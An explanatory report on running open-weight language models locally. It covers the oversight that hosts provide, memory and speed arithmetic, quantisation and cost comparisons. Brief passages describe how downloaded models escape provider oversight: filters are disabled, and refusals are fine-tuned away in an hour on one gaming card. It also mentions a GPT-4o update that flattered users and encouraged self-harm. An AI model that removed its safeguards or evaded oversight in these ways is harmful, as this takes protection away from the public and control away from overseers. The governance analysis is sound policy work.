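# Running open-weight language models on consumer hardware: costs, trends and AI governance

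## What running a model locally means and what oversight a hosting company provides

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one over the internet through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a computer in a company's data centre produces the answer. Some people instead download a model and run it on their own computer, such as a desktop with a gaming graphics card or a recent laptop. Once downloaded, the model can run offline, and no company handles the user's requests or the model's answers.

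The download consists mostly of the model's weights. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that the developer's computers adjusted during training to improve the model's predictions of the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is about three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model is called inference. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the computer combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Anyone who has the weights and enough memory to hold them can do this without the developer's involvement.

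Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that alters a model's behaviour, such as its tone, its grasp of a specialist subject or the requests it refuses. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that needs several servers in a data centre. Its developer used R1's outputs to fine-tune smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families, which run on ordinary machines. Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits, sometimes as few as three instead of the original 16 or 32, but the model loses some quality.

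A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights. People often call such models "open source", but version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Most downloadable models don't meet this definition, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. The difference matters less for oversight than it might seem, because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

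### One prompt, three arrangements

Suppose a lawyer wants a summary of a client's draft contract.

If the lawyer uses the developer's own service, the contract goes to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its main models. The company checks the account, may filter the text, runs the model, may filter the answer, and sends it back. It usually also keeps a copy for a while. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives 30 days as the normal limit for keeping inputs and outputs sent through its API, the channel that other companies' software uses.

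The lawyer could instead pick an open-weight model and send the contract to an outside company that has downloaded the weights and runs them in its own data centre. Amazon's Bedrock service offers OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models in this way. **This arrangement still has a provider**, but it is Amazon rather than the developer. Amazon has customer accounts and terms of use, and it can refuse service.

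The lawyer can do without a provider only if the weights are on their own laptop. A program such as Ollama or LM Studio then loads them, and the contract never leaves the machine. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* states that the company has no access to prompts that people process locally, though it may collect data such as the app version and the number of requests. LM Studio tells users that it could not retrieve their data even if they asked, because the software has no user-specific tracking. However, it is easy to stop working locally without noticing, because Ollama also offers cloud-hosted models, and prompts to those pass through its service.

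Much writing on open-weight models does not distinguish between using a model through an outside host and running it on a private computer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that open-weight models "generally cannot be centrally monitored". This is true in that nobody can monitor every copy of a model, but each host can monitor its own customers. Tse and colleagues point out that serving or fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so most individuals who use one will probably go through a host. A finding about "open-weight models" may therefore have little bearing on models run on a laptop.

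Renting hardware falls between running a model locally and using a hosted one. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) distinguishes customers of a hosted model from those who rent the bare hardware and run their own model on it. Checking what the renters do might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it. The rental company still knows who pays the bill and can switch the machine off.

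### What a provider can do

A provider can identify its customers, keep logs, filter requests, suspend accounts, change or withdraw the model, and answer to a court or regulator. Almost none of this oversight applies when someone runs a model on their own machine, though the details differ for each measure, and some hosts have already given up part of this oversight.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for a few uses, which involve a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An outside host could require the same, but nobody is there to check the identity of someone running a model on a private machine. The download itself may leave a record, since Ollama lists IP addresses and model download metadata among the data it collects. That record would show only that somebody downloaded a file, not what they did with it or whether they gave a friend a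 copy on a USB stick.

Hosting companies differ widely in what they log. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many of them, sorts them into those that routinely store nothing, those that may keep prompts only to prevent abuse, and those that keep prompts for a stated period and may train on them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts gpt-oss. Another host, Tinfoil, runs gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B inside a sealed part of the hardware where it cannot read the prompts or answers, according to DuckDuckGo, which offers Tinfoil's models in its chat service. Tinfoil could still stop serving the models. With local use, any chat history is stored on the user's own disk, and the user can delete it.

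Only part of a hosted model's filtering remains when the model runs locally. The separate programs that screen prompts and answers stop being a safeguard because, as Casper and colleagues note, anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights remain in the downloaded file, but users can remove them, sometimes quickly. Sokhansanj cites researchers who needed 100 examples and one hour on a single consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly all the unsafe prompts it had originally refused.

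Hosted and local models differ most in who can change them. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but it reaches only those who choose to install it. An outside host can replace its own copy for all its customers at once, but it cannot change copies held elsewhere.

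A provider can retire a hosted model by choice or under orders, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026. Removing a model that people can download may not end access to it. Sokhansanj reports that when the model repository Hugging Face took down a model that someone had fine-tuned on 4chan's notoriously hateful /pol/ board, the model stayed available elsewhere.

Account suspension is the clearest example of oversight that local use lacks, because running a model locally involves no account. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations. AWS also reserves the right to cut off Bedrock customers who break its terms, whichever model they use. A banned customer can still move to another host or to a local model.

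Authorities can also demand user data from a hosting provider. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026, and 620 for other details such as names, email addresses and payment records. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 224 requests for such details and 75 for content, and it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75. People in private lawsuits can also request data, and OpenAI (2026) publishes instructions for serving it with a subpoena. With a local model, a court can still order the owner to hand over the computer, and a regulator can still pursue the developer, but no third party holds a second set of records.

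Running a model on a private machine removes the hosting company's oversight, but that oversight is already much weaker for some customers than for others. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats and API content that it would normally have deleted, an obligation that ended on 26 September. The order did not cover business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts. OpenAI still runs automatic safety checks on these customers' interactions. But according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing checks look at each interaction separately, while some serious risks may become visible only across several. In August 2026 the company was previewing a system to close that gap.

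### Sokhansanj's diagnosis of "local AI"

Sokhansanj, an engineer at Drexel University who also practises law, argued in July 2025 that AI policy had tacitly assumed that AI would keep running in huge data centres operated by a few large companies. Usage monitoring, content filters and compulsory labels on AI-generated material all need an operator whom a regulator can find. "Local AI", Sokhansanj's term for open models on hardware that users control, has no such operator. Even a national firewall does little good, because a model downloaded once, or carried into the country on a disk, can then run without contacting a foreign server.

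Sokhansanj distinguishes open models run in data centres from those run at home, because a data centre requires heavy investment and a physical site, both of which make oversight easier. Later work has not always made this distinction. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that rules aimed only at the biggest cloud companies will leave the use of open-weight models ungoverned. That is true of models run on home computers but not of gpt-oss on Bedrock, where one of the biggest cloud companies runs the model.

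The evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than the argument for it. In May 2025 Sokhansanj gave simple prompts to several hosted models and to models running on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The hosted models refused to write election disinformation, except that Mistral's Le Chat wrote some about the United States but not about France. The local models generally complied. Most of the local models also held back when asked for violent political content, and the clear exception was a version of Qwen3-8B that somebody had modified to remove its refusals. Sokhansanj does not present this as a rigorous test, and it cannot separate the effect of losing a host from the effect of using smaller models, which may have had weaker safety training. Sokhansanj also concedes that misuse of local models is hard to trace and that direct evidence of real-world harm is limited.

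The diagnosis applies only to rules that depend on observing how a model is used. A duty to test a model before release falls on the developer wherever the model later runs, and a law against fraud applies to fraudsters whatever software they used to write the emails.

### Why people run models locally

Privacy is the reason people most often give for running a model locally. Lawyers worry that a provider's logs could expose confidential work or even cause a client to lose legal privilege. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested whether open-weight models could write the scripts that prepare data from long-running population studies. The models reproduced human-written scripts reasonably well, and no sensitive records left the building, but people still needed to review the code. The best-performing models needed high-end consumer hardware. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes an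 AI interviewer that can use local models, partly to keep participants' stories confidential and partly to comply with European data protection law. In that paper, "local" means servers that the researchers control rather than consumer hardware.

People also run models locally so they can keep using the same version. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, complains that providers often retire model versions that people depend on. A model file on a disk doesn't change, so a scientist can repeat an experiment with exactly the same model. A local model also works without an internet connection, such as on a plane or in a remote village.

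*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of the hobbyists, analyses 134 posts and their comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run their own models. One member's workflows had broken after a provider changed its model without notice. Another used a model in therapy and needed to protect patients' privacy. Many disliked the filters on commercial services and wanted models that would write horror stories or erotic role-play. They also complained that the software was hard to install, and Raffel, who favours local models, agrees that choosing a model and setting it up is still a chore. The posts date only from March 2023 to January 2025 and come from enthusiasts, so they are better evidence of members' motives than of how common each motive is.

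The forum's members disagreed about cost. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. Another estimated that an Apple computer with an M4 chip would have to run at full load for six years before it became cheaper than paying OpenAI. Both could be right, because only the second estimate includes the price of the machine.

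So when does local use pay? And when someone does move to a local model, for whatever reason, what oversight is left?

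## Working out which models a home computer can run

Comparing the cost of local and hosted models requires knowing which models a given computer can run. That depends largely on how much fast memory the computer has and how quickly it can read from that memory, both of which are listed on its specification sheet. This is why some open-weight models run on a gaming PC while others, though just as free to download, need a data-centre server.

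### Memory for the weights

A label such as "27B" means that a model has 27 billion parameters, which for this purpose is another word for weights. Each weight takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so:

gigabytes for the weights = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits each, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory. That is too large for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card with 32 GB. At an average of 4.5 bits per weight, the model needs about 15 GB and fits easily.

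Model files tend to be a little larger than a label like "4-bit" suggests. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about trying out local models, lists Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 55.6 GB as published and 16.8 GB in a popular 4-bit version. The smaller file averages nearly five bits per weight because it also contains scaling factors and keeps some weights at higher precision.

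### Memory for the context

The weights are not the only thing in memory. While a model writes, the software keeps intermediate results for every token so far, which saves recalculating them for each new token. This store is the key-value cache. It grows with the context, meaning everything the model has to take into account: the conversation, any documents the user has pasted in, and the model's own reasoning. In a standard design:

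bytes for the cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

Layers are the stages of calculation that each token passes through in turn. Within a layer, several heads work in parallel to relate the current token to earlier ones. Each key-value head stores two lists of numbers per token, a "key" and a "value", which is where the 2 comes from. The head size is the length of each list.

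Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, has 64 layers and eight key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, its key-value cache takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or about a quarter of a megabyte. A context of 32,768 tokens, roughly 25,000 words, takes 8.6 GB. At the model's limit of about 131,000 tokens, the length of a novel, the cache takes 34 GB, nearly twice as much as the weights at 4.5 bits. A machine that can handle short chats can therefore run out of memory when someone gives the same model a book.

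Storing the cache at four bits instead of 16 cuts its size to about a quarter. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, found that this lowered the accuracy of 14- and 32-billion-parameter models by less than one percentage point. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one method lowered the average score by less than two points, but another lowered it from 63 to 6.

Developers can also design models that need less cache. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a very large Chinese open-weight model, lists 93 layers, 69 of which use a form of attention whose memory stays the same size however long the text gets. The cache grows only in the other 24, so the formula above gives far too high a figure for such a model unless one counts only those 24 layers.

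To be safe, a user should leave several gigabytes free. *Local AI comes from China and fits on a consumer GPU*, a blog post by the owner of a gaming laptop with 24 GB of video memory, allows roughly 17 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model including its context. A file the size of Willison's would leave hardly any of that 17 GB for context.

### The speed ceiling

To write one token, a computer has to read every weight that contributes to it. When only one person is using the model, this reading takes longer than the calculations, which gives a simple upper limit:

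tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second from its memory. With 15 GB of weights, it can generate at most about 118 tokens a second, or nearly 90 words, much faster than anyone reads. Quantisation makes a model faster as well as smaller. At 16 bits per weight, the limit would be 33 tokens a second, even if the card had enough memory to hold the weights.

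The computer also has to read the cache for each new token, so generation slows as a conversation gets longer. Qwen2.5-32B at 4.5 bits has 18 GB of weights and can generate at most 100 tokens a second on this card. A context of 32,768 tokens adds 8.6 GB to read, which lowers the maximum to 68.

Actual speeds are lower than the ceiling. Willison's 16.8 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B wrote 25.6 tokens a second, so the computer was reading about 430 GB of weights a second. The formula covers only writing. The software processes many prompt tokens together, so calculation speed is usually the limit at that stage. Someone who asks for a summary of a long contract may wait a while before the first word appears.

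The formula assumes one user at a time. A hosting company can read the weights once and produce a token for each of many customers, which is a large part of why hosted tokens can be so cheap. The number of simultaneous users also affects which format is best. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) found that storing weights at four bits was the most cost-efficient choice for answering requests one by one, as a home computer does. For a busy server, using eight bits for both the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) was better.

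### How quantisation works

Quantisation replaces precise weights with whole numbers from a small set. The simplest version, as Kurtić and colleagues describe it, works on one block of weights at a time. A small block might contain the four weights −0.31, −0.04, 0.10 and 0.44.

Four bits can store the whole numbers from 0 to 15. The software first divides the gap between the largest and smallest weights by 15 to get the scale, which is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05. It then subtracts the smallest weight from each of the four weights, divides by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. For −0.04, this gives 0.27 ÷ 0.05 = 5.4, which rounds to 5. The file stores these whole numbers, along with the scale and the smallest weight. When the model runs, the software reverses the steps and gets 5 × 0.05 − 0.31 = −0.06, an error of 0.02.

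| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Stored at 3 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.31 | 0 | −0.31 | 0 | −0.31 |
| −0.04 | 5 | −0.06 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 0.44 | 15 | 0.44 | 7 | 0.44 |

Three bits allow only eight values, so the steps are more than twice as wide. The average error rises from 0.0075 to 0.0175, and one weight changes sign.

Real blocks are larger, often 128 weights, so that the scale adds little to the file size. But one unusually large weight can make the rest of its block less accurate. If the last weight in the example were 3.44 instead of 0.44, the scale would rise to 0.25, and 0.10 would come back as 0.19. Smaller blocks limit this error to fewer weights but need more scales.

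AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) reduces rounding errors in the weights that multiply the largest inputs, where errors do the most harm to the result. It finds these weights by running sample text through the model. It then multiplies them by some factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, so the product is unchanged apart from rounding. With a factor of two and the same step size, the rounding error is half as large relative to the weight. GPTQ, the main alternative, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the errors it has already introduced.

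MXFP4 and NVFP4 are storage formats that some recent chips can calculate with directly. In both, a weight's four bits stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. The values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. In MXFP4, each block of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scale, which must be a power of two, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, uses blocks of 16 and allows scales between the powers of two, so it fits each block more closely. The extra scales bring it to 4.5 bits per weight, the figure used for the 27-billion-parameter model above.

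### How much quality a model loses

In most evaluations, careful 4-bit quantisation lowers a model's performance only slightly. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which have between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The 4-bit versions kept between 96% and nearly 100% of the original models' average score on two collections of benchmarks.

Losses grow quickly below four bits, especially in small models. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, on mathematics, science and programming. With AWQ at four bits, a 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.8 points on average and a 1.5-billion-parameter one lost 1.4. At three bits, the larger model lost 3.2 points and the smaller one 16.6. Losses were up to four times as large on hard competition problems as on easy ones, so a test of easy questions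 can make a quantised model look better than it is.

A bigger model at fewer bits per parameter is still usually a better use of the same memory than a smaller model at more bits. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a 32-billion-parameter model at three bits took up about as much space as a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, roughly 14.5 GB, but scored around 17 points higher on a programming benchmark.

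Quantised reasoning models may also write more before they answer, which uses up some of the gain in speed. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept its accuracy at four bits but wrote 4–14% more reasoning, depending on the method, and 43% more with plain rounding. On one benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model took 292 seconds at four bits and 285 seconds at 16, although it could write each token faster at four bits. These tests used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so differences of a point or two in accuracy mean little. Liu and colleagues had seen no such lengthening at four bits in somewhat older models, but both groups saw it at three bits.

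Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found that quantizing a 1.5-billion-parameter model to three bits with AWQ cut its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and made its reasoning four and a half times as long. In 52% of its failures, the model had already written the correct answer but then moved on to something else. Making words such as "wait" and "but" less likely shortened the reasoning by 12–23% on average, usually without loss of accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only about four points at three bits. At two bits, models whose reasoning looped more often lost more accuracy, according to *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026).

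Quantization can also reduce performance on long inputs. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on tasks that included finding facts in up to 128,000 tokens of text. Eight-bit versions lost less than one point on average. At four bits, the average loss was 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with nf4, which is the default in some popular software. Losses varied widely between models. On a multilingual search task, nf4 lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points but did not harm the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B. Losses in other languages were up to five times as large as in English.

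Kurtić and colleagues found much smaller losses on long inputs, less than two points for the two Llama models they tested. Their average included inputs as short as 4,000 tokens, while Mekala and colleagues concentrated on 64,000 and above, which may explain some of the gap. Both studies used models from 2024, so neither shows how much a current model loses. Anyone who wants to search long documents with a local model, particularly in a language other than English, should test the exact model file they plan to use.

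Developers can avoid much of the loss by training a model with quantisation in mind. Liu and colleagues measured a 12-point drop for a 32-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, but they had quantised the weights, activations and cache to four bits after training. Moonshot AI instead used MXFP4 weights during the later stages of training Kimi K3, so that the model could adapt to the rounding, and kept its activations at eight bits. The 4-bit file of such a model is the original, so there is no better 16-bit version to compare it with.

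### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary "dense" model, every weight contributes to every token. A mixture of experts divides most of its layers into many groups of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. The next token may use different ones, so all of the experts have to be in memory. The memory a model needs therefore depends on its total number of parameters, while its speed depends on the number active for each token.

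Alibaba's model names include both figures. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. At 4.5 bits it takes up 20 GB, more than the dense 27-billion-parameter model, but the computer reads only about 1.7 GB per token. On an RTX 5090 the formula gives a ceiling of more than 1,000 tokens a second. Actual speeds are much lower because other steps in the calculation become the bottleneck, but the gain is still large. Willison got 103 tokens a second from Ornith, another mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, compared with 25.6 from the dense Qwen3.6-27B. The two runs may not have used the same machine, but the difference is in the expected direction.

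A slower model can be the better choice. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, tried both Qwen3.6 models and recommended the dense one, finding it slower but more powerful. The dense model also made the laptop uncomfortably hot.

### When a model doesn't fit on the card

If a model is too big for the graphics card, the software can leave part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. The model still runs, but a typical desktop reads from this memory at about 90 GB a second, one-twentieth the speed of an RTX 5090's own memory.

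The time per token is then the sum of two reading times. Suppose a tenth of the 15 GB model has to sit in ordinary memory, perhaps because a long context has filled the card. Reading the part on the card takes about 8 milliseconds and reading the rest takes about 17, so the ceiling falls from 118 tokens a second to about 41. With half the model in ordinary memory, it falls to about 11. *Local AI comes from China and fits on a consumer GPU* warns that speed falls by a factor of tens as soon as a model spills into ordinary memory, and calls this a wall rather than a slope. The post gives no measurements, and the figures here show a steep but gradual decline, with the loss approaching a factor of 20 only when almost nothing is left on the card. Real losses can be worse than the formula suggests, because the main processor also calculates more slowly than the graphics card.

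Spilling into ordinary memory slows a mixture-of-experts model less than a dense one. Even if all of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were in ordinary memory, the computer would have to read only 1.7 GB per token, which would allow at most about 53 tokens a second.

Apple's recent machines and Nvidia's small DGX Spark avoid this split because their main and graphics processors share one large pool of "unified" memory. *Local Models Within Reach*, a blog post by a software developer, points out that data then doesn't have to move between two separate stores. Willison's laptop has 128 GB, four times as much as an RTX 5090. Their memory has lower bandwidth, though. Apple's M4 Max chip reads up to 546 GB a second and the DGX Spark 273 GB, so they can generate at most 36 and 18 tokens a second with the 15 GB model.

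Mixture-of-experts models suit computers with a lot of fairly slow memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in MXFP4, has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active. It needs 62 GB of memory, far too much for any single gaming card, but it fits on a 128 GB laptop with plenty of room for context. Whether it counts as a model for consumer hardware depends on whether that term includes computers with this much memory.

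### A model that fits and one that doesn't

The newest model built for home use, Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December 2026. 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article, reports that it has about 3 billion active parameters, accepts contexts of up to a million tokens and runs on a 24 GB card once quantised. The quantised weights take just under 20 GB (35 × 4.5 ÷ 8), so they do fit on the card, but they leave only about 4 GB for everything else. A million tokens would fit into 4 GB only if the cache took about 4 kilobytes per token, around one-sixtieth of what Qwen2.5-32B needs. A given machine may therefore have room for only a fraction of the advertised context length.

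Kimi K3 is at the other extreme. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, had a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). At eight bits per parameter, it needed about 1,000 GB. Moonshot AI lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Together with the shared parts, these make up 104 billion active parameters. At MXFP4's 4.25 bits per parameter, K3's weights take up nearly 1,500 GB, which is more than K2 needed even though each parameter takes about half as many bits.

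| Model and bits per weight | Memory for weights | Read per token | Ceiling on a 32 GB card (1.8 TB/s) | Ceiling on a 128 GB laptop (546 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 27B, 16 bits | 54 GB | 54 GB | does not fit | 10 tokens/s |
| Dense 27B, 4.5 bits | 15 GB | 15 GB | 118 tokens/s | 36 tokens/s |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, 4.5 bits | 20 GB | 1.7 GB | about 1,070 tokens/s | about 320 tokens/s |
| gpt-oss-120b, 4.25 bits | 62 GB | 2.7 GB | does not fit | about 200 tokens/s |
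| Kimi K3, 4.25 bits | 1,490 GB | 55 GB | does not fit | does not fit |

It would take 47 RTX 5090s to hold Kimi K3 in memory, not counting any cache. The model card on Dell's website lists one compatible Dell machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an updated model released in the autumn, is the same size. 问舟 (2026) warns in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for a Chinese technology site, that being able to download the model is very different from being able to run it locally.

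An owner could still read the weights from a solid-state drive. *Local Models Within Reach* mentions a Samsung drive, due in laptops in 2027, that reads 11.4 GB a second. At that rate, reading the 55 GB needed for each token takes nearly five seconds, so a 500-token answer takes about 40 minutes. Keeping frequently used weights in memory would help, but Kimi K3 also writes out its reasoning before every answer, which can add thousands of tokens. That speed might be acceptable for a single question left running over a weekend, but not for a conversation or for writing software.

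An open model is thus not necessarily small enough to run at home, even if another in its family is. 凤凰网's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two Qwen3.8 models whose weights Alibaba released in August. One has 27 billion parameters and runs on a home graphics card when quantised. The other has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and would need about 1,350 GB of memory at 4.5 bits per parameter, some 90 times as much as the smaller model.

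## Comparing the cost of local and hosted use

A local model saves money only once the savings on hosted tokens have covered the price of the hardware. The time this takes is the break-even time:

break-even time in days = hardware price ÷ (tokens per day × (hosted price per token − local running cost per token))

The local running cost is mostly electricity. Suppose a graphics card costs $2,000 and its owner generates a million tokens a day. If a hosted service charges $2 per million tokens and the electricity to generate them locally costs $0.20, the owner saves $1.80 a day and breaks even after 1,111 days, or about three years. Someone who generates twice as many tokens breaks even in half the time. If the electricity costs more than the hosted tokens, the owner never breaks even.

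The break-even point depends on the mix of input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, because providers charge for them separately and output usually costs several times as much. Prices also change while the owner is waiting to break even. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor. Graphics card prices, meanwhile, have risen because of a memory shortage. TechSpot found the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999, selling for about $5,000 in early September 2026. By mid-November, the cheapest one at a large US retailer cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

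### Two studies of business use

In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested whether small and medium-sized businesses could run models on consumer graphics cards instead of using hosted ones. They ran Qwen3-8B, Gemma3-12B, Gemma3-27B and gpt-oss-20b on three Nvidia cards, the RTX 5060 Ti, 5070 Ti and 5090, sometimes using two cards together. They measured speed and power use across 79 configurations, varying the quantisation format, context length and number of simultaneous requests.

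At $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, electricity cost between $0.001 and $0.04 per million output tokens for short requests and for questions about documents of roughly 8,000 tokens. With 32,000-token documents, it reached $0.22. Including the price of the card, spread over two years, brought the total to about $0.02–0.09, compared with $0.19–0.23 for the cheapest hosted models considered. The 40-to-200-fold saving over these models in the paper's abstract counts only electricity. With the hardware included, local use is about 2 to 12 times cheaper.

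Even that requires very heavy use of the card. At 30 million tokens a day, a card processes 21.9 billion tokens in two years, so a $2,000 purchase price adds $0.09 per million tokens before electricity. At one million tokens a day, it adds $2.74 per million, 12 times what OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano cost.

The abstract also gives a break-even time of under four months at 30 million tokens a day. The paper's results support this when local use is compared with GPT-5 mini, but mostly not when it is compared with the cheaper GPT-5 nano. The last column below applies the same formula to one million tokens a day.

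| Hardware | List price | Days vs GPT-5 mini, 30M tokens/day | Days vs GPT-5 nano, 30M tokens/day | Days vs Claude Opus 4.5, 30M tokens/day | Years vs GPT-5 nano, 1M tokens/day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | $500 | 15 | 73 | 1 | 6 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $900 | 27 | 132 | 2 | 11 |
| RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 59 | 292 | 4 | 24 |
| Two RTX 5090s | $4,000 | 118 | 585 | 9 | 48 |

The shortest times in the table come from comparing unequal models. Knoop and Holtmann treat Opus 4.5 as a frontier model and don't suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model matches it. They consider Gemma3-27B and gpt-oss-20b close to GPT-5 mini on harder tasks, but Gemma3-27B doesn't fit on a single 16 GB card such as the 5060 Ti. The $500 card could run gpt-oss-20b, but with 32 requests in progress, users waited nearly eight seconds for the first word of each answer.

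GPT-5 nano is the most useful comparison because its price in the study matches that of hosted Qwen3-8B. LLM Suite, a price-tracking site, lists the hosted model at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. The nano column therefore also shows roughly how long a card running Qwen3-8B takes to pay for itself compared with using the hosted version.

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, covered a wider range of sizes but calculated their results from published figures instead of measuring them. They compared nine open-weight models with five expensive hosted ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus:

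| Open-weight models | Hardware | Hardware price | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 24–32 billion parameters | One RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 0.3–3 months |
| Medium, 70–120 billion | One or two A100 data-centre cards | $15,000–30,000 | 2.3–34 months |
| Large, 235 billion to 1 trillion | Four to 16 A100s | $60,000–240,000 | 4.3–69.3 months |

Only the small models in this table run on consumer hardware, and their break-even times are much too optimistic. Pan and colleagues assume that the card generates tokens at full capacity throughout every working day, or 95 to 127 million tokens a month. Yet they recommend these models to businesses that use fewer than 10 million. At 10 million a month, the best-performing small model would take about 29 months to pay for itself against GPT-5, compared with 2.3 months in their results.

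The paper's speed figures are also doubtful. It gives a speed of 200 tokens a second for a dense 32-billion-parameter model at eight bits per weight. The weights alone would fill the card's 32 GB, leaving no room for a key-value cache, and the card's memory bandwidth would limit a single user to 56 tokens a second. The calculation also assumes two output tokens for every input token, which overstates the cost of hosted services for anyone who mainly wants documents summarised. It leaves out staff costs, which the paper lists as future work.

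### Why a busy card is cheap and an idle one is not

Both studies spread the cost of a card over far more tokens than one person normally uses. Thirty million tokens a day averages 347 per second. A card can reach such rates only by batching, which uses each reading of the weights for many requests.

Serving many requests at once greatly increases a card's total output. With Qwen3-8B on one RTX 5090, Knoop and Holtmann measured 2,677 tokens a second for 32 simultaneous short requests, 4,678 for 64 and 6,894 for 128. As the number of requests rose, the speed for each user fell from 84 to 73 to 54 tokens a second. For a single user, memory bandwidth would limit the same card to about 390 tokens a second. With 128 requests, the card can therefore produce nearly 18 times as much as one person could get from it, while using little extra power.

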